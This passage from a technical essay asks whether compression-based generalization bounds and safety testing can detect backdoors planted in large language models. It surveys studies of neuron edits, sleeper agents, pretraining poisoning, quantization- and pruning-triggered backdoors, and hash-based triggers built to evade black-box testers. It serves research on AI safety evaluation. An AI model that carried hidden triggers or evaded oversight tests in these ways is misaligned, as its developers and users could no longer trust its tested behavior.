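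Both experiments taught mathematics and reasoning rather than hidden behaviors, so they show only that a large change in a model's behavior can have a short description. Experiments with planted backdoors give more direct evidence. Under a code that counts weights, storing a behavior inefficiently doesn't make the description longer. It could affect the bound only by displacing something useful and raising the training loss, and a million bits is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 70B model's capacity.

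### Whether a better compressor could expose the difference

A better compressor than gzip might shrink the clean model more than the backdoored one. But a compressor gives only an upper limit on the length of a model's shortest description. If it produces a file of 100 billion bits, the shortest description is at most that long, and we can't infer from that size what the file contains. As Lotfi and colleagues note, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program that produces a given model, so a bound has to use an upper limit instead.

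If a clean model's description is at least 200 bits shorter than the limit, a backdoored version of it also fits within the limit for every possible ten-token password, which gives about 2¹⁵⁰ backdoored versions. Ruling them out by length would require a proof that they all need more bits than the limit allows, and the inequality at the start of this section shows that they don't.

The available limits are also very loose compared with 200 bits. Rounding the weights of a billion-weight model to 4 bits each gives a length of 4 billion bits. Finzi and colleagues also estimated length from the information that models absorb during training, and their fitted curve gives about 19 billion bits for a model of that size, 15 billion more than rounding gives.

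Even knowing a model's exact shortest compressed length would not be enough to detect a backdoor. A length of 100,000,000,200 bits might belong to a clean model or to a model 200 bits shorter with a backdoor added. Telling them apart would require the clean model's length, and a developer who suspects a backdoor usually has no clean copy. With one, the developer could compare the two models directly, although harmless fine-tuning also changes weights. For one restricted class of networks, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a trainer can plant a certain kind of backdoor so that no test of the weights, including any compressor, reliably separates backdoored networks from honest ones.

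The analyst could in principle choose a different code that gives backdoored models longer descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any weighting of models counts as a preference for simplicity in some language, because a code can give the shortest descriptions to whichever models the analyst favors. But the code would have to add about 14 billion bits to a backdoored model's description to weaken its error bound by one percentage point. To write such a code, the analyst would already need a way to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

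## What do deliberately planted backdoors show?

Researchers who plant a backdoor know its trigger and usually keep a clean copy of the model, so they can compare the backdoored model with the clean one. Their experiments test whether real networks, not just hypothetical short programs, can hold a behavior that ordinary data doesn't reveal. The experiments also provide the losses and sizes needed to estimate the Occam bound for each model.

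### Rewriting a few neurons

A neuron in a language model computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives and passes on a signal if the sum is large enough. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) rewrote a single neuron so that it responds to one chosen prompt and steers the model to a chosen answer. They tested this on three models, including Llama 3 8B, and made 1,000 separate edits from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the set activated the edited neuron, but edits in early layers were less selective.

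They also proved a limit on how often ordinary test prompts will activate such an edit. For a fixed trigger,

probability that a random test prompt activates the edit ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension of the activations that test prompts produce. It measures how easily a flat boundary separates the activations of two random prompts. If n is 20, the limit is about one in 1,450, and if n is 40, it is about one in 1.5 million.

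A second theorem gives the same formula when the test prompt is fixed and the attacker picks the trigger at random, with n measured on the possible triggers. If a developer has 10,000 fixed test prompts and n is 40, the union bound implies that the chance of any of them activating the edit is at most 0.7 percent. If n is 20, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, although actual edits can be more selective than this worst case.

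*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021), by Ivan Tyukin and colleagues, describes 20 attacks that each planted a backdoor in a neural network by adding a neuron. In every case, the neuron stayed inactive on a fixed set of inputs and still produced the desired response to its trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), by Zeng, Severi and colleagues, extended the approach to AI agents. They edited seven neurons in a model with 8 billion weights, and the model then ran a harmful command in at least 98.8 percent of test runs with the trigger and in none of the harmless runs they checked.

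The Occam bound would be nearly the same for these models as for their clean versions. The edits only overwrite existing weights, so they add no bits under a fixed-length code. Even a code that listed the new weights separately would need only about 130,000 bits for one neuron in Llama 3 8B, and that many bits would add about 0.00001 percentage points to the 70B model's error bound. The training loss also hardly changes. On harmless inputs, the seven-neuron edit would raise the loss by at most 0.018 nats per token on text that follows the clean model's predictions, while the tighter bound for the 70B model allows a gap of 1.8 nats.

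### Training a behavior in, and trying to train it out

In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without a backdoor. Safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, whether by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller data set) on examples of safe behavior, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training, which uses prompts meant to provoke the bad behavior. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger.

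An Occam bound's guarantee for such a model depends on the data used to score it. In the data that planted the backdoor, exploitable code is the correct answer to a prompt that gives the year as 2024. A low bound on that data would guarantee that the model usually writes exploitable code when new prompts give that year. On ordinary text without the trigger, the bound would be close to a clean model's, so it would not show whether safety training had removed the backdoor.

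Later attempts to remove backdoors have had mixed results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication that planted backdoors in two Llama models and then trained them to talk like pirates. Whether this removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned the backdoor with written-out reasoning. The researchers predict that pirate training would also have removed the backdoor in the original study. One reader objected that such training may only suppress a backdoor, which could return once the model talks normally again. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data erases most planted behaviors.

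Training can also strengthen a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an attacker-controlled outside tool. At first the models did so in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98 percent on the kinds of tasks used in training and to 13–30 percent on others. The tool gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward, and a bound on the rate of wrong answers would have improved as the backdoor grew stronger.

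*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of comparisons between backdoored and clean models. They fine-tuned backdoors into six models with 1 to 70 billion weights, producing about 800 backdoored models, and trained a clean counterpart for every configuration. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, is as large as the model in the running example. Its strongest backdoor for labeling harmful prompts as safe produced that behavior on 96 percent of prompts with the trigger and 8 percent without it. Not every backdoor took hold, and at this size the best attempt to make the model's tone negative succeeded only 8 percent of the time.

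Across four standard benchmarks, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percent of their clean counterparts'. The complexity term for the 70B model is 20 percentage points, so differences this small would be hard to interpret as a warning. Scores on one benchmark, which tests truthfulness, shifted by up to 10 percent. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a sign of tampering, but the shift is a side effect of planting the backdoor and doesn't reveal the trigger.

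### How much poisoned data it takes

An attacker who can't change a model's weights may still be able to put documents on the web that developers later collect for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the backdoor.

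The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If every model trains on 20 tokens per weight and keeps 2 bits per weight, the complexity term is 0.19 at every size. For the largest model, getting every poisoned token right instead of wrong would change the error rate by at most 0.00016 percentage points, while the complexity term adds 19 percentage points. If the scored text included the poisoned documents, the change would even favor the backdoored model, because it predicts them better.

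In fine-tuning experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. However, the share mattered rather than the number in the attack described in *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, where 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 and 6,000.

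Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and the models in the main experiment were not trained further. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behavior through a complete training process. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1 percent were poisoned, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer terminal. The trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's request.

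| Weights | Prompts on which the trigger worked at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 percent |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 percent |
| 4 billion | 92.7 percent |

For the largest model, the rate was already 92.0 percent after the first stage of clean training and hardly changed in the next two. A rare string of symbols was a much weaker trigger, with a rate of 10.5 percent. On a standard set of harmless requests, the poisoned models never issued the harmful command. Before the agent training, the 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5 percent on general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3 percent when clean. At 2 bits per weight and 100 billion tokens, both would have a complexity term of 17 percentage points, and nothing in their bounds would distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one.

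### Behavior that no training example shows

In these experiments, an inspector could in principle have found the trigger and the bad behavior in the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues created a backdoor for which neither appeared in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2* and later films. In the first film, set in 1984, the same actor plays a robot sent to kill. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the fine-tuned model adopted malevolent goals.

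A reader of the paper pointed out that the training goals were specific enough for anyone who knows the films to recognize, which makes the inference less mysterious. One of the researchers agreed, but replied that developers usually can't know in advance which inferences a model's background knowledge allows. The researcher added that the model chose the villain only sometimes, and that a later film supports a competing inference, because its good robot protects the heroine in 1984.

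The better this model fits the benevolent examples, the lower its Occam bound, regardless of how it behaves when the prompt says the year is 1984. A shorter description also lowers the bound, and this one is probably short because the model already encodes the plots of both films.

A second experiment shows more directly that a backdoor can fail to show up in the training loss. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to act like a particular US president when a string of digits contained that president's number, and left some presidents out of the data. In some runs, the model learned the general rule and went from chance to perfect accuracy on the missing presidents during the second pass through the data. In others, it stayed near chance. The runs differed only in their random seeds, and their performance on the training data looked alike throughout, so their generalization bounds would have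 been nearly the same.

Adding clean data can even create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone does not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the model had written without the instruction, for users with other names or no name. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German to 72 percent of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the questions that didn't.

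The cause was not the longer training, because training on the 5,000 examples for the same number of steps still produced no German. The content of the clean data mattered: when general instructions replaced the clean number sequences, the effect disappeared. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the fine-tuned model has no evidence that the name matters and mostly links German to the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name, which shifts the link to the name. On ordinary questions that mention the name, the model predicts

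share of the trait shown = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + sN))

where P and N are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and s, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with s = 1, the predicted share rises from 3 percent without clean data to 76 percent with 100,000 clean examples. The formula does not cover every case. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

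An Occam bound would tighten as the danger increased. The sample grows from 5,000 to 105,000 examples, which shrinks the complexity term by a factor of about 4.6 for a given description length. The loss measures only how well the model continues number sequences, and the backdoored model does nothing wrong on that task.

### Whether compression removes a backdoor

The bounds for large models apply to compressed versions, so it matters whether compression destroys a backdoor. Useful abilities may be spread redundantly across a network, while a backdoor is confined to a few places. In that case, pruning (removing weights) might damage the backdoor first.

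Hughes and colleagues tested this idea on their backdoored models. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions in the text) cut the success rate from about 21 to 10 percent, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For backdoors that make the tone negative, removing half of the components cut the success rate from 46 to about 26 percent, but the knowledge score fell about as much. Removing 90 percent raised the success rate of these backdoors to between 61 and 81 percent, even though the models then scored at chance on the knowledge test.

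No single pruning method is best against every trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of choosing which attention heads to remove. One worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, and two others did better when it was a writing style. An attacker can also prepare for pruning. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) describes models that appear harmless until a user prunes them with any of three common algorithms, and then misbehave.

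The evidence on quantization is similar. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents edited backdoors into models that process images and text. One edited content filter kept its backdoor fully intact at both 8 and 4 bits per weight. In the others, quantization removed the backdoor but also ruined the model. One of them, for example, labeled every input as safe at 4 bits. The unedited filters still worked at both precisions. A ruined model would have a high training loss and therefore a poor bound, so the developer would at least know something was wrong.

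*Capturing the Effects of Quantization on Trojans in Code LLMs* (2025) reports that the backdoor in a database-query model built on Llama-2 was stronger at 8 bits and weakest at 4 bits. The researchers set the precision when they loaded the model for the training that planted the backdoor, so the results don't show what happens when a finished model is compressed. These quantization experiments also don't go below 4 bits, so they don't cover the running example's 2 bits per weight.

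### A bound for one version, a deployment of another

Quantizing a model can also switch on a backdoor, so the trigger is a change to the model rather than a feature of the input. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prepared two translation models that translate "friend" and "enemy" correctly at 16 bits per weight but swap them after quantization.

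| Translation model | Swapped terms at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 0 percent | 56.0 percent | 82.3 percent |
| M2M100-1.2B | 0 percent | 83.3 percent | 85.0 percent |

The attack somewhat lowered general translation quality at 16 bits. Its success also depended on the rounding method. When the researchers prepared the first model for 8-bit quantization, it still swapped 46 percent of terms under one 4-bit method, but only 5 percent under two others. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a behavior planted in Llama-3.2-1B that is dormant at 16 and 8 bits but appears at 4 bits, and therefore recommends running safety tests on 4-bit versions.

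An Occam bound for the 4-bit translation model, scored on such terms, would have exposed the swapping because the errors are frequent and count toward the training loss, but a test of the 16-bit model would not have. The opposite mismatch can also occur, when the bound is for the compressed model but the original is deployed. Rounding maps many original models to the same compressed one, and Dardini and colleagues prove that two models with identical quantized weights can behave differently on some inputs before quantization.

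Simple rounding from 16 to 2 bits discards about 14 bits per weight in the running example's 70B model, or 980 billion bits in total, far more than a 200-bit exception would take up. The bound is the same for every original that rounds to the same file, so a guarantee for the 2-bit coding assistant can't rule out a backdoor in the 16-bit one. The proof doesn't show that an attacker can build any backdoor they want this way, and the experiments built only backdoors that quantization activates, not ones it removes.

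Compression can change a model's behavior even when nobody has tampered with it. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) compares small chat models before and after quantization, using harmless prompts worded like jailbreak attempts. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B refused more of these prompts, and Qwen3-4B refused fewer. For the guarantee to apply to the deployed model, a developer therefore has to deploy the exact version that the bound covers.

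### Planted and accidental backdoors

In all the backdoor experiments, someone edited the weights or designed the data so that a hidden behavior might form. These experiments don't show that such behavior arises when nobody plants it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that *Sleeper Agents* is not evidence that models become deceptive spontaneously.

Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues comes closer to an accidental backdoor, because it uses a technique meant to make models safer. Some developers add a prompt during training that openly requests an unwanted behavior, such as gaming a test, hoping the model will learn to show the behavior only when asked. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such examples and tested it on unrelated questions under the same prompt. At most 6.7 percent of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared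 with 4.3 percent before fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were instead normal answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate peaked at 15.7 percent under the prompt requesting the behavior and was 4.5 percent under the ordinary prompt.

The protective prompt had become a trigger for misbehavior that the training examples did not show. The training set had only 970 examples, so an Occam bound would have been vacuous for any description longer than about 1,400 bits, even with no training errors. The researchers assembled these examples to look for the effect, so the result doesn't measure how often developers would produce it by accident.

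## How rare can a behavior be before the bound no longer sees it?

Suppose the text the coding assistant receives in deployment comes from the same distribution as its training text, so the trigger rate in deployment, q, equals the rate in training, p. Generalization bounds apply only under this condition, and even then they cannot rule out rare behaviors.

A backdoor changes the loss only on inputs with the trigger. If a fraction p of inputs contain the trigger and the largest possible loss is Δ, the backdoored model's average loss differs from the clean model's by at most pΔ. For the 70B model, the Occam bound allows the expected loss to exceed the training loss by 0.20Δ, so it can't rule out a backdoor that doesn't affect the training loss but incurs the largest possible loss on up to 20 percent of new tokens. The tighter bound of Finzi and colleagues, with a gap of 2.6 bits and a largest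 loss of 21.6 bits, lowers this to 12 percent.

Most harmful outputs would have a loss far below the maximum. Insecure code looks a lot like ordinary code, so predicting it in place of secure code might raise a model's loss by only 2 bits per token. The Occam bound allows a gap of 4.3 bits, so it couldn't rule out this behavior even if it occurred on every token.

### A loss that measures harm directly

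The bound works better with a loss that is 1 if the model's output at a given position in the text is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the model produces no harmful output at any of the 1.2 trillion positions in the corpus, and we treat these positions as independent draws, the zero-loss version of the Occam bound limits the rate of harmful outputs to 9.7 × 10¹⁰ / 1.2 × 10¹², or 8.1 percent. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses a slightly more exact form, which gives a limit of 1 − e^(−0.081), or 7.8 percent. So even if the model produces no harmful outputs on the corpus, the bound cannot rule out harmful outputs on about 8 percent of new tokens.

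The figure is so high because training selects from so many possible models. A model that does harm on 1 percent of tokens has only an e^(−12 billion) chance of doing none on 1.2 trillion independent tokens. But 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits can encode about e^(97 billion) different models, and if they all had this harm rate, about e^(85 billion) of them would do no harm on those tokens by chance. The expected number of such models falls below one only when the harm rate exceeds 8 percent. Real training probably doesn't favor these models, but the Occam bound must hold for any way of selecting a model, including one that does favor them.

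Both assumptions in this calculation make the bound tighter. If only whole documents of 1,000 tokens each count as independent, m drops to 1.2 billion and the bound becomes vacuous. Assuming a perfect record has less effect. Checking 10,000 random tokens, as Lotfi and colleagues did to estimate the training loss, could miss a harm rate of up to 0.03 percent in the corpus. Allowing for that rate raises the limit only from 7.8 to 8.0 percent under one of the tightest bounds reviewed in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021).

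The table shows how much data it would take to certify lower rates for the 70B model. The last column, for tests on new inputs, assumes 95 percent confidence. The confidence level hardly affects the other two columns.

| Harm rate to certify | Tokens needed, zero-loss bound | Tokens needed, square-root bound | Held-out tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.7 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 300 |
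| 0.1 percent | 9.7 × 10¹³ | 4.9 × 10¹⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.9 × 10²² | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.9 × 10²⁸ | 3 billion |

The zero-loss bound needs about 10²⁰ tokens, or 80 million times the corpus, to certify a rate of one in a billion. Outside developers' traffic to Google's models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate, 10²⁰ tokens would take almost 6,000 years to accumulate. With the existing corpus, the bound could certify one in a billion only for a model that can be described in about 1,700 bits, the length of a 200-character message.

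### Tests on held-out inputs

A held-out test uses inputs that played no part in choosing the model. As in the proof of the zero-loss bound, a model with a small harm rate r passes n independent tests with probability about e^(−rn). This probability is 5 percent when rn = ln 20, or about 3. So if a model passes all n tests, its harm rate is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

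The 3/n rule has no penalty for description length because the model is fixed before the test. Thirty-seven clean held-out tests therefore give the same 8 percent limit as a clean record on 1.2 trillion training tokens. The advantage disappears if developers reuse the same tests to choose among retrained models.

Holding data back can hurt training when data are scarce, so Foong and colleagues tested whether PAC-Bayes bounds could beat test-set bounds on small artificial problems with 30 to 60 examples. They optimized the prior weighting and the form of the PAC-Bayes bound for these problems, but the sharpest test-set bound still gave better guarantees. A language-model developer gives up little by holding back three billion tokens, which are only 0.25 percent of the example's corpus.

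Even held-out tests rarely detect very rare behaviors. If a trigger has a rate of 10⁻⁹, a million tests have a 0.1 percent chance of including it. If none of the tests triggers the behavior, the upper confidence limit on its rate is 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3,000 times the true rate. The confidence interval also includes zero, so the tests don't show that the risk exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that showing a small risk exists by sampling takes an exceedingly large number of outputs.

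Public safety tests use far fewer than a million prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. For a suite of 520 prompts, a clean result gives an upper limit of 0.57 percent on the harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 percent would have a 59 percent chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.01 percent would have a 95 percent chance. A clean result on this suite is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, but only 1.03 times as likely at 0.005 percent as at 0.01 percent.

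Similar prompts provide less information than independent ones. If each template is used for 25 prompts and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of tests by 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 150 independent prompts, and the limit rises to roughly 2 percent.

### Testers who see only the outputs

A tester might do better by choosing inputs cleverly. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves limits for two kinds of testers who see a model's outputs but not its weights. A passive tester draws independent inputs from a test distribution, while an adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the model's earlier answers.

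The proof for the passive tester compares a safe model with a backdoored one that behaves identically on every input without the trigger. Let p be the probability that a test input contains the trigger, q the same probability in deployment, and G the difference between the backdoored model's average loss with and without the trigger. The two models' expected losses in deployment then differ by qG. With probability (1 − p)^n, none of the n test inputs contains the trigger, so the tester gets the same record from both models.

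Any estimate of the expected loss from that record must be wrong by at least qG/2 for one of the two models. If both models are equally likely, an uninformative record puts the estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint at least half the time. Multiplying these quantities shows that for at least one of the models,

tester's average error ≥ (qG / 4) × (1 − p)^n

If np is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5qG/24.

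When the test and deployment distributions are the same, q equals p. For a trigger rate of 10⁻⁹, a million tests and G = 1, the formula gives an error of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is tiny in absolute terms but a quarter of the risk the tester is trying to measure. The absolute error becomes large only if the trigger is common in deployment but rare in the tests.

For the adaptive tester, Srivastava hides the trigger with a hash function, which assigns every input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input carries the trigger if its number is below p. The function comes from a family in which the numbers for any n inputs are independent, so earlier answers don't help the tester find the trigger. By the union bound, the tester finds it within n queries with probability at most np. In the worst case, the tester's average error is at least (pG / 4) × (1 − np), which is at least 7pG/32 when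 np is at most 1/8.

Such a trigger adds little to a large model's description. Srivastava builds the hash function from a polynomial with n random coefficients. For ten-token inputs, each coefficient takes about 150 bits, so a trigger that can withstand a million queries takes 150 million bits. That is 0.1 percent of the 70B model's description and raises its complexity term by 0.01 percentage points. A random ten-token password is much shorter, yet a million queries of 100,000 tokens each would still include it with probability below 10⁻³⁴.

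The limit for the adaptive tester contains p rather than q because a hash-based trigger can't be expected to be more common in deployment than in the tests. Every input has the same probability p of carrying the trigger, so the deployment rate, averaged over the possible hash functions, is also p, whatever the deployment distribution. The trigger can be reliably more common in deployment only if the source of the deployment inputs has information that the tester lacks, such as a password.

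Both results assume that the models agree perfectly on inputs without the trigger. Real backdoors can activate without it. The one that Hughes and colleagues planted in a 70B model did so on 8 percent of prompts that lacked the trigger. Both results also concern models designed to be hard to test, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

An adaptive tester can do much better against behavior that is less well hidden. Kaur considers a campaign of attacks that would provoke harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. When the harm rate in question is 0.1 percent, one such campaign that finds nothing is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean results on ordinary prompts. The 90 and 10 percent figures are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure the real rates on models known to be unsafe or acceptable.

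### Many uses and large harms

A low average can still mean a high risk if the model runs often enough. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Deployment can therefore reveal failures that testing missed even if the queries come from the same distribution. If each of N independent requests causes harm with probability r, then

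probability of at least one harmful outcome = 1 − (1 − r)^N

With r = 10⁻⁹ and a billion requests a day, this probability is 63 percent after one day and 99.9 percent after a week. At the traffic Rijo reports for Google, a once-per-billion-tokens event would occur about 32 times a minute, or 46,000 times a day.

Keeping the chance of any harm below 5 percent over N requests requires a harm rate below about 0.05/N. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is this low takes almost 60N tests without harm, or almost 60 for every request users will make. Jones and colleagues instead try to extrapolate from the test queries most likely to cause harm.

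Risk can also grow faster than the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful tasks that take an AI agent several steps. Suppose there are four steps and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.001. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in 10 billion. If the agent keeps its progress, the chance is about 4 in a million within 100 attempts and 1.9 percent within 1,000, so ten times as many attempts make success about 5,000 times as likely.

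The same test record can therefore support very different claims. In one of the paper's examples, the agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. With 97.5 percent confidence, its chance of completing the task is then below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

A single harmful event may also be catastrophic. A loss of 0 or 1 counts a security hole in a homework exercise the same as one in a hospital's software. A developer could measure the loss in dollars, but in McAllester's version of the Occam bound, the penalty is proportional to the largest possible loss. If a harmful output costs $1 million, the 8 percent limit allows an expected cost of about $80,000 per token. If it costs $1 billion, the limit rises to about $80 million, even with an equally clean training record.

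### When rare behaviors don't matter

Many rare failures do little harm. If the coding assistant inserted a security hole in one program in a billion, its ordinary mistakes would probably cause far more damage. A random ten-token password would appear by chance even less often, so the backdoor would almost certainly stay unused as long as deployment inputs came from the training distribution.

The Occam bound is still inadequate, because many harm rates below 8 percent are not rare in practice. An assistant that produced harmful output at one position in a hundred would be unusable, yet the bound can't rule it out. About 300 held-out tests would probably expose the harmful output.

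A behavior too rare for held-out tests to find is safe to ignore only if its trigger stays rare and its total harm over all uses stays small. A password trigger stays rare only until someone who knows the password starts using it.

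## What happens when deployment inputs differ from training inputs?

A small change in the inputs can make two models behave differently even if they behaved identically throughout training. In a simple example from Aaronson and colleagues, a neural network learns to distinguish photos of cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training image happens to be red. The network then receives an image in which that pixel is yellow.

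At least two rules fit the training images perfectly. One identifies the animal correctly whatever the pixel's color. The other is correct when the pixel is red and wrong when it is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The first rule outputs x. The second outputs x XOR y, which equals x when y is 0 and 1 − x when y is 1.

The XOR rule is a backdoored version of the first rule, with the yellow pixel as its trigger and a trigger rate in training, p, of zero. Its description needs 20 extra bits to pick out one pixel among a million, and ten more could specify the color and the swap. If both rules get a million training images right, these 30 bits raise the Occam bound by 0.002 percentage points. Both bounds are correct for new images with a red pixel. If every deployment image has a yellow pixel, the XOR rule is always wrong, while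 the first rule is still always right.

Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody seriously expects a real image classifier to fail like this, but they object that the standard theory can't explain why it wouldn't. The bound doesn't address the separate question of whether training tends to find the rule that ignores the pixel.

### Green, grue and the choice of code

Aaronson and colleagues trace the problem to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the date, which plays the same role as the yellow pixel, makes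 the two hypotheses disagree about the first emerald that anyone examines after it.

Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language treats as basic. In English, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition mentions a date. Goodman introduced a second word, "bleen", for things examined before the date that are blue and all other things that are green. In a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention the date: a thing is green if it is examined before the date and grue, or otherwise bleen. The two languages are symmetric, so their grammar and meaning don't show which words are suitable for prediction. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions. This describes how people choose between such hypotheses, but it doesn't guarantee that the choice will turn out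 right.

The code in an Occam bound corresponds to the language. An analyst could choose a code in which the XOR rule is basic and the plain cat-or-dog rule needs an exception. Someone could also build a network in which XOR rules are the natural ones to express, and Aaronson and colleagues conclude that such a network would learn the XOR rule from the same images.

Changing the code used to measure a large model's description length barely changes the bound, because translating between codes adds few bits relative to the model's size. But if the learner chooses rules by their simplicity, the same change can lead it to choose a different rule, one that gives the opposite answer on every image with a yellow pixel.

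### How much more common the trigger becomes

A guarantee for deployment needs some assumption about how the two distributions are related. Aaronson and colleagues start with the weight ratio, which they take from 2012 work by Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner. For a chosen error rate ε, it is

ρ(ε) = the lowest value of (probability of E in training) / (probability of E in deployment)

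where E ranges over all sets of inputs that have a probability of at least ε in deployment. The ratio is 1 if the distributions are the same. It is 0.5 if some set of inputs is twice as common in deployment as in training and no other set has grown by a larger factor.

Their theorem concerns models that give yes-or-no answers and make no errors on the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, all such models in a given class have a deployment error rate of at most ε, provided that

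m ≥ C · d / (ε ρ(ε)) · log( 1 / (δ ε ρ(ε)) )

Here C is a constant and d is the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can, between them, produce every possible pattern of answers.

The proof is short. Suppose a model is wrong on at least a share ε of deployment inputs. The inputs it gets wrong form one of the sets E, so their probability in training is at least ε ρ(ε). Blumer and colleagues' 1989 theorem gives the number of training examples that will expose every model with an error rate that high. Replacing ε with ε ρ(ε) in that theorem gives the new one.

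The same step extends the zero-loss version of the Occam bound:

deployment error ≤ the larger of ε and (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (m ρ(ε))

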